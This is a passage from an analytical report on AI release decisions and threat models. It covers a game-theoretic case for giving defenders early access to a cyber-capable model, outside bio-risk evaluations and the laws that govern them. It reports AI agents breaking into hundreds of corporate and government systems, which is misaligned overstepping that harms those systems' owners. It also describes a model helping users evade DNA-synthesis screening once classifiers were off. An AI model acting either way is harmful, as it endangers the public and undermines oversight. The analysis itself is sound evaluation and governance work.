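A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. To get each side's average total time, divide one by the weekly chance of success for each step and add the results. An attacker with Mythos Preview would need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model would need about 10.2 weeks, including one to ship the patch.

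| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Only defenders | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

On average, the defender finishes first only in the last row of the table. Giving everyone the better model speeds up both sides but increases the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks.

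These averages leave out what happens after the patch ships. In the model, people take nine weeks to install it everywhere, a figure based on industry data. Until then, an attacker with an exploit causes damage each week in proportion to the share of users who remain unprotected. The researchers calculate the best strategy for both sides by working backwards from the final week. They repeat this for every possible head start and choose the one with the highest value of:

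> company's payoff = defender's welfare − weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay

Defender's welfare is the negative of the damage, minus a small cost for each action the defender takes.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, about a fifth. Defenders' welfare rose by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Assuming each week of delay lowered the company's payoff by 0.05 units, the full delay lowered it by 1.2 units, leaving a net gain of about 2.3.

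The researchers then varied the probabilities at random within their estimated uncertainty. Giving defenders access first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these trials, depending on which new AI model the company was releasing. The figure for Mythos Preview was 95%.

#### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The conclusion that a head start helps defenders is close to an assumption, because in this game weakening the attacker can never hurt the defender. Any period in which only the defender has the better AI model must therefore help the defender or make no difference. The calculation adds an estimate of how large the benefit is and whether it is worth the delay.

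That estimate rests on weak inputs. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results and other evidence to five simulated experts, all versions of the language model GPT-5.1, and averaged their estimates of the weekly probabilities. They had no public data on what a delay costs an AI company, so they chose a cost from the range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay would be best. The best head start becomes shorter as that cost rises. They therefore present 168 days as approximate and say that their model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

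The best head start also depends on the number of flaws, and was typically only 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. Real defenders deal with thousands of flaws at once, but the model becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws.

Some assumptions favour defenders. Defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and no attacker obtains the restricted AI model by stealing it or posing as a defender. But the assumption that the attacker cares only about causing damage, whatever the cost, overstates the harm.

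The model's most important omission is other AI companies. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by 30 April anyone could use GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was about as useful to attackers, the defenders' head start lasted around three weeks, rather than the nine weeks until Fable 5's release. Even nine weeks would be slightly less than the model's average time to ship one patch. The model also leaves out safeguards, which both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had. If these worked, attackers got less help than the public releases would suggest, and the head start effectively continued. Landolt and colleagues list both competition and safeguards as possible extensions.

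Project Glasswing provides some evidence that defenders can use the time well. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This seems a much larger gain than Epoch AI's review would suggest. But the count depends on both the model and how hard Mozilla searched, so a fair comparison would give both models the same time and budget.

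### A restriction without a threshold

Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview even though it had no threshold. Anthropic could lift the restriction at any time, defenders used the early access to fix real flaws, and Epoch AI later confirmed that the model was well ahead of the trend. Waiting to write and debate a threshold would have made the restriction pointless. A threshold would not necessarily have led to more caution, since OpenAI's threshold allowed it to release a comparable model to everyone.

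However, the restriction is almost impossible to test as a policy. As with GPT-2, a lack of misuse would not show whether the restriction had worked or had been unnecessary. The decision also does not show how Anthropic would treat another model seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic could restrict or release that model without contradicting anything it had promised.

The best argument for leaving such decisions to judgement is that a threshold can miss the danger. AISI's 32-step attack test seemed demanding when no model could finish it, and a developer might reasonably have based a threshold on it, as Anterola and colleagues later proposed. But AISI expects such tests to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. The test also includes no defenders, so a developer that relied on the score alone could miss a model that was much better at avoiding detection. This is a reason to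 allow restrictions that no threshold requires, but developers should still explain them, since they can state their grounds on the day they impose one.

For example, Anthropic could have announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview wrote exploits no public model could write, and that its partners needed 24 weeks to fix the flaws they were finding. It could have promised to review its restriction on access if another company released a comparable model or if partners fixed 90% of the serious flaws sooner. Outsiders could have checked the first claim by running the same tests on public models, and the partners could have reported their progress without describing the flaws. When GPT-5.5 came out about three weeks later, Anthropic would have had to lift the restriction or explain which difference between the models still justified it.

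## Who can check the threat model, before and after release

To check a developer's claim about a model, an outsider needs four things that the developer controls:

| What the outsider needs | What the outsider can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The attacker profile | Whether the testers had the right skills, time and money |
| The test settings | Whether the model failed because of a small budget or weak elicitation |
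| The unredacted result | Whether the developer left out tests that went badly |
| The model with and without its safeguards | Whether the model lacks an ability or only refuses to use it |

Published reports supply only part of the information needed to check a threat model. Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, counting the criteria each report at least partly met for each biological or chemical benchmark. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

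An outsider may be unable to repeat a test even with a full description of it. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on proprietary tests, and sometimes have to, as with the GPT-6.2 test Turner describes, which uses 21 unpublished experiments. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared measurement procedure so that auditors could at least compare companies.

Anyone can test an open-weight model. Zhang notes that developers often defend open-weight releases by arguing that more researchers can then audit the model. But outsiders' findings can affect the release decision only if the developer gives them access before publishing the weights.

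### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

The model's results on knowledge tests were unsurprising. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 22%, but it did worse than earlier models on two other tests. OpenAI already treated its main models as High in biology, so it had little reason to change anything because of these scores.

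The important finding concerned refusals. DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one test measures whether a model will help someone evade that screening. SecureBio ran it on versions of the same model with different safeguards:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused | What the version shows |
|---|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% | What the model can do |
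| Classifiers off, as first supplied | 2.1% | Whether the model refuses on its own |
| Classifiers off, after OpenAI's update | 100% | Whether the update worked |
| All the safeguards planned for release | 100% | What an ordinary customer would get |

Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request with their classifiers off. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but its advice could still have been useful for a dangerous sequence.

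The finding contradicted the claim that the model would still refuse if someone got past the classifiers. An evaluator with only the public version would have seen a 100% refusal rate and missed the problem. An evaluator with only the unprotected version would also have missed it, because that version isn't supposed to refuse. Ordinary customers were never exposed, since the classifiers blocked every request. The problem mattered for attackers with a jailbreak and for vetted users for whom OpenAI might switch off the classifiers.

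The test changed what OpenAI released, which few of the tests in the previous two sections did. It is less clear how well the repair worked on other requests. By 6 November OpenAI knew which test its model had failed, so refusals of new requests would have been better evidence than refusals of the same ones. The case also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the repair had taken a month.

An outside evaluator can report a weakness, but the developer decides whether it is serious enough to fix. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. Unless the developer has set a minimum refusal rate beforehand, readers can't tell whether 66% is a failure.

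Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending them. To try to address this, SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* commits the organisation to rules that build on AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the methods and compared its work with AEF-1.

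Testing time is harder to negotiate. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. In a week before release, an outsider can use benchmarks and expert questioning to test a model's refusals and knowledge, but can't test whether novices using the model succeed in a laboratory. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks.

On 1 December, two weeks after the launch, the government evaluator AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It reported that both models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The network was a much harder target than the undefended one in AISI's earlier test, so this result was better evidence about the Critical threshold. But AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do.

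### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A reviewer can also examine the argument a developer builds from all its tests. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. The Trust must also approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. This makes it harder for Anthropic's managers to avoid a review or pick a lenient reviewer, although the company still proposes the reviewers.

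Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for novel weapons, while saying that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A reviewer could ask what further help would have put it above the threshold. The answer would be useful to others only if the reviewer had the unredacted evidence and was allowed to publish a disagreement.

A reviewer can't check the facts in a report just by reading it. A reviewer who relied on Anthropic's description of its safeguards would have missed that the biological classifiers weren't checking contractors' conversations. Finding that gap would have required access to the systems or their logs.

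Anthropic may release a model between Risk Reports. Version 3.3 of its policy, from May 2026, refined how the company updates its assessment of individual models between reports. Reviewers who don't see those updates may be examining the case for a model that customers have already stopped using.

Employees have much of the information that outsiders lack. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy against retaliation that gives staff more ways to report violations and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation. These measures help only if the safety policy is specific enough for an employee to recognise a violation.

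### What the law requires

| Rule | What developers must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments when releasing a model, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Which thresholds and tests to use, and whether outsiders test the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Meet similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Much the same |
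| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Explain to the EU's AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable, and use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | How to measure biological risk and report the results |
| White House accord, voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | What the auditors will compare the company with until minimum standards exist |

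According to Anterola and colleagues, both state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't escape the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

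However, SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds, then penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. A company can be caught breaking a promise to act at a 14% success rate, but almost never a promise to act on "meaningful uplift". The law therefore makes precise commitments more useful to the public but riskier for the company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, shows both effects. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold", which comes close to stating what would falsify the threat model. It also sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. But the final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider can't say that a particular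 score should have led to a different decision. In one respect the document is more precise than the Preparedness Framework. Its middle tier for cyberattacks concerns help for "small organizations", whereas the Preparedness Framework's equivalent High threshold doesn't describe any attacker.

The EU's AI Office has more information than the public, but it may struggle to use it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, found that developers use different methods, baselines and formats, so officials can't easily compare their biological tests. Officials also know little about how companies monitor and respond to new findings before and after release. Most tests cover the public version of a model, and programmes for vetted users get less consistent attention.

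Neglecting vetted users leaves a serious gap, because developers now give them the model versions with the weakest safeguards. GovAI's priorities include testing the programmes that grant this access, reporting uplift in a standard format and linking each capability threshold to a named response. The last two would let an official compare a developer's result with what it had promised to do.

In the United States, the federal checks are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. An audit of internal controls could establish whether a company followed its own procedure,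 but the auditors would also need to be able to examine and repeat the tests to establish whether the threat model behind the procedure was right.

An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The agencies must also develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability and decide when a model counts as high-risk. Officials could then hold every company to the same measure, but the public would not know what it was. The article adds that there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general.

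### Predicting what will happen after release

Tests before release measure a model and its safeguards as they were on the days of testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts at different times. SecureBio now regularly runs 542 biological prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Over a month most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The increase probably helped biologists, but it also shows that safeguards can change after launch without a new model, and that a developer's launch results can go out of date.

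A threat model can also predict what people will do with a model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, starts from the premise that such an attack has happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur. By writing them down before any attack, the researchers made it harder for anyone, including themselves, to claim afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

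In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that the attacker in a major attack will probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. His definition of a major attack uses the same casualty and damage figures as the two state laws, so people could agree on whether one had occurred.

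An attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict this expectation. The prediction needs a definition of "poorly safeguarded" that doesn't depend on the attack, such as one based on a refusal rate or the time skilled testers need to find a jailbreak. Otherwise, people could treat any successful attack as proof that the safeguards were poor, and nothing could contradict the prediction. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attacker used.

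Predictions about the first major attack also remain untested until one happens, and a single attack is weak evidence about a claim that begins with "probably". A developer can learn sooner by predicting smaller and more common events:

| Assumption in the threat model | What the developer should see after release | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need the model's help for months | Suspicious accounts return to the same project for weeks | The most worrying accounts finish in an afternoon |
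| Novices are the main danger | Most blocked requests show little training | Most come from people with advanced skills |
| Attackers can easily switch models | Attempts move to other models when safeguards tighten | Attackers keep trying the same model |

Only the developer can see most of the evidence for or against a threat model, so the developer should record the threat model's predictions before release and let an auditor compare them with the logs afterward.

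Observed misuse can also reveal threats that the developer left out. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer Center paper, found that the group used AI in combat and daily operations. This refutes any threat model that assumes such groups aren't interested in AI, but it doesn't show that AI brings them closer to a biological weapon.

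Juelich also describes an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress. In November 2026, the office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings. That finding contradicts a claim that the safeguards reliably stop such requests. But the investigation doesn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison group. A developer whose threat model covers only weapons of mass destruction and hacking might not have tested for bombings.

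CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Evidence from Boko Haram fits that view, but it also fits the view that a catastrophic attack is coming, because the two views predict much the same thing until an attack occurs. Researchers could tell the two views apart earlier by looking for failed attempts at mass-casualty weapons in which AI had solved a problem that stopped earlier groups.

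The AI itself may also cause the surprise. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. A threat model that starts with a malicious user would not have predicted this, however well the developer had described that user.

### The surge in recorded software flaws

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

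The steady share may sound reassuring, but 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, compared with at most about 700 the year before. Different threat models predict different patterns:

| If AI mainly helps people to | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and report flaws | Double | Stay the same | Falls to 0.7% |
| Exploit flaws | Stay the same | Double | Rises to 2.8% |
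| Do both | Double | Double | Stays at 1.4% |

The data fit the last row best, so they count against the claim that AI has helped only defenders. They don't show that AI helped attackers write exploits, because attackers may use a fixed fraction of public flaws. Investigators also count only the exploitation they notice, and attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws. Above all, the count treats every exploited flaw alike, although one flaw in widely used software can do more damage than a thousand others.

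Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious disclosures that people called "Black October". Emergency security teams were reportedly under strain, which he takes as a sign of "the system working". Someone more worried could take the same reports as a sign that defenders were falling behind. The two could settle their disagreement by agreeing beforehand on a measure, such as the time from a flaw's disclosure to its repair. Lambert also cautions against reading too much into thefts from cryptocurrency companies, because hackers had been robbing these companies for years.

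None of these figures shows whether a developer should have released a particular model. To judge that, investigators would have to know which models people used to find and exploit the flaws. A developer could still say before a release that it would tighten access if, for example, the exploited share doubled within six months and investigators linked a tenth of those attacks to its model.

### Which details can stay secret

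A developer can usually publish the attacker profile, the baseline, the threshold and the promised response without helping attackers. It can withhold details such as a working jailbreak or the step at which testers failed. SB 53 lets companies redact material for reasons such as public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A trusted reviewer can check the secret part and publish a conclusion, such as "the developer used the threshold it had set, and two of 60 participants succeeded". The public then depends on the reviewer's honesty and skill. Using two reviewers, chosen by someone other than the developer, would reduce that dependence.

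A *sealed advance record* protects against a different problem, that the developer might change its secret plan after seeing the result. It relies on a hash function, which turns a document into a short string of characters:

1. The developer writes down the secret threshold, the test settings and the response, and adds a long random number so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing.
2. It calculates the string for that document and publishes the string before the test.
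3. After the test, it gives the document to a reviewer, who calculates the string again.
4. If the strings match, the developer has not changed the document, because even one different word would produce a different string.

The developer could cheat by sealing one document with a threshold of 10% and another with 30%, then showing the reviewer whichever suits it. A public registry that accepts only one record per test would prevent this. The seal also can't show that the threshold was sensible or that the developer reported the result honestly, so a reviewer is still needed.

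### When safeguards hide the threat

As with GPT-2, an absence of attacks could mean either that the precautions worked or that the threat was never real. Suppose a threat model predicts one major attack every two years without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 90% of them. The expected number of attacks falls to 0.05 a year, so the chance of a year without any is 95%, compared with 100% if the threat were imaginary. A year without attacks therefore barely distinguishes the two explanations. Even ten such years in a row would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the threat were imaginary as if it were real.

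Attempted attacks are more informative than successful ones because an attempt can leave a record even when safeguards block it. If a threat model predicts 200 serious blocked attempts a year and the developer finds two, either the prediction or the monitoring is wrong. The developer can check the monitoring by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many of their attempts it detects. If it detects most of them, the prediction was probably too high, although some real attackers may have heard about the safeguards and never tried.

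Developers can also look at places where the safeguards are missing. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse in the contractors' conversations that its classifiers had failed to check, but contractors are unlikely to be terrorists, so this is weak evidence about the public. Open-weight models offer a better comparison. If one reaches the ability that a developer considers dangerous, and attackers have had years to use it without any increase in attempts or harm, the developer should doubt its threat model. If harm rises instead, the developer has evidence that its safeguards were preventing harm, but only after people have been hurt.

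Nobody should remove safeguards from a public model just to find out whether they were necessary. Controlled tests can measure the model's uplift and the strength of its safeguards, but not how many people would try to misuse it.
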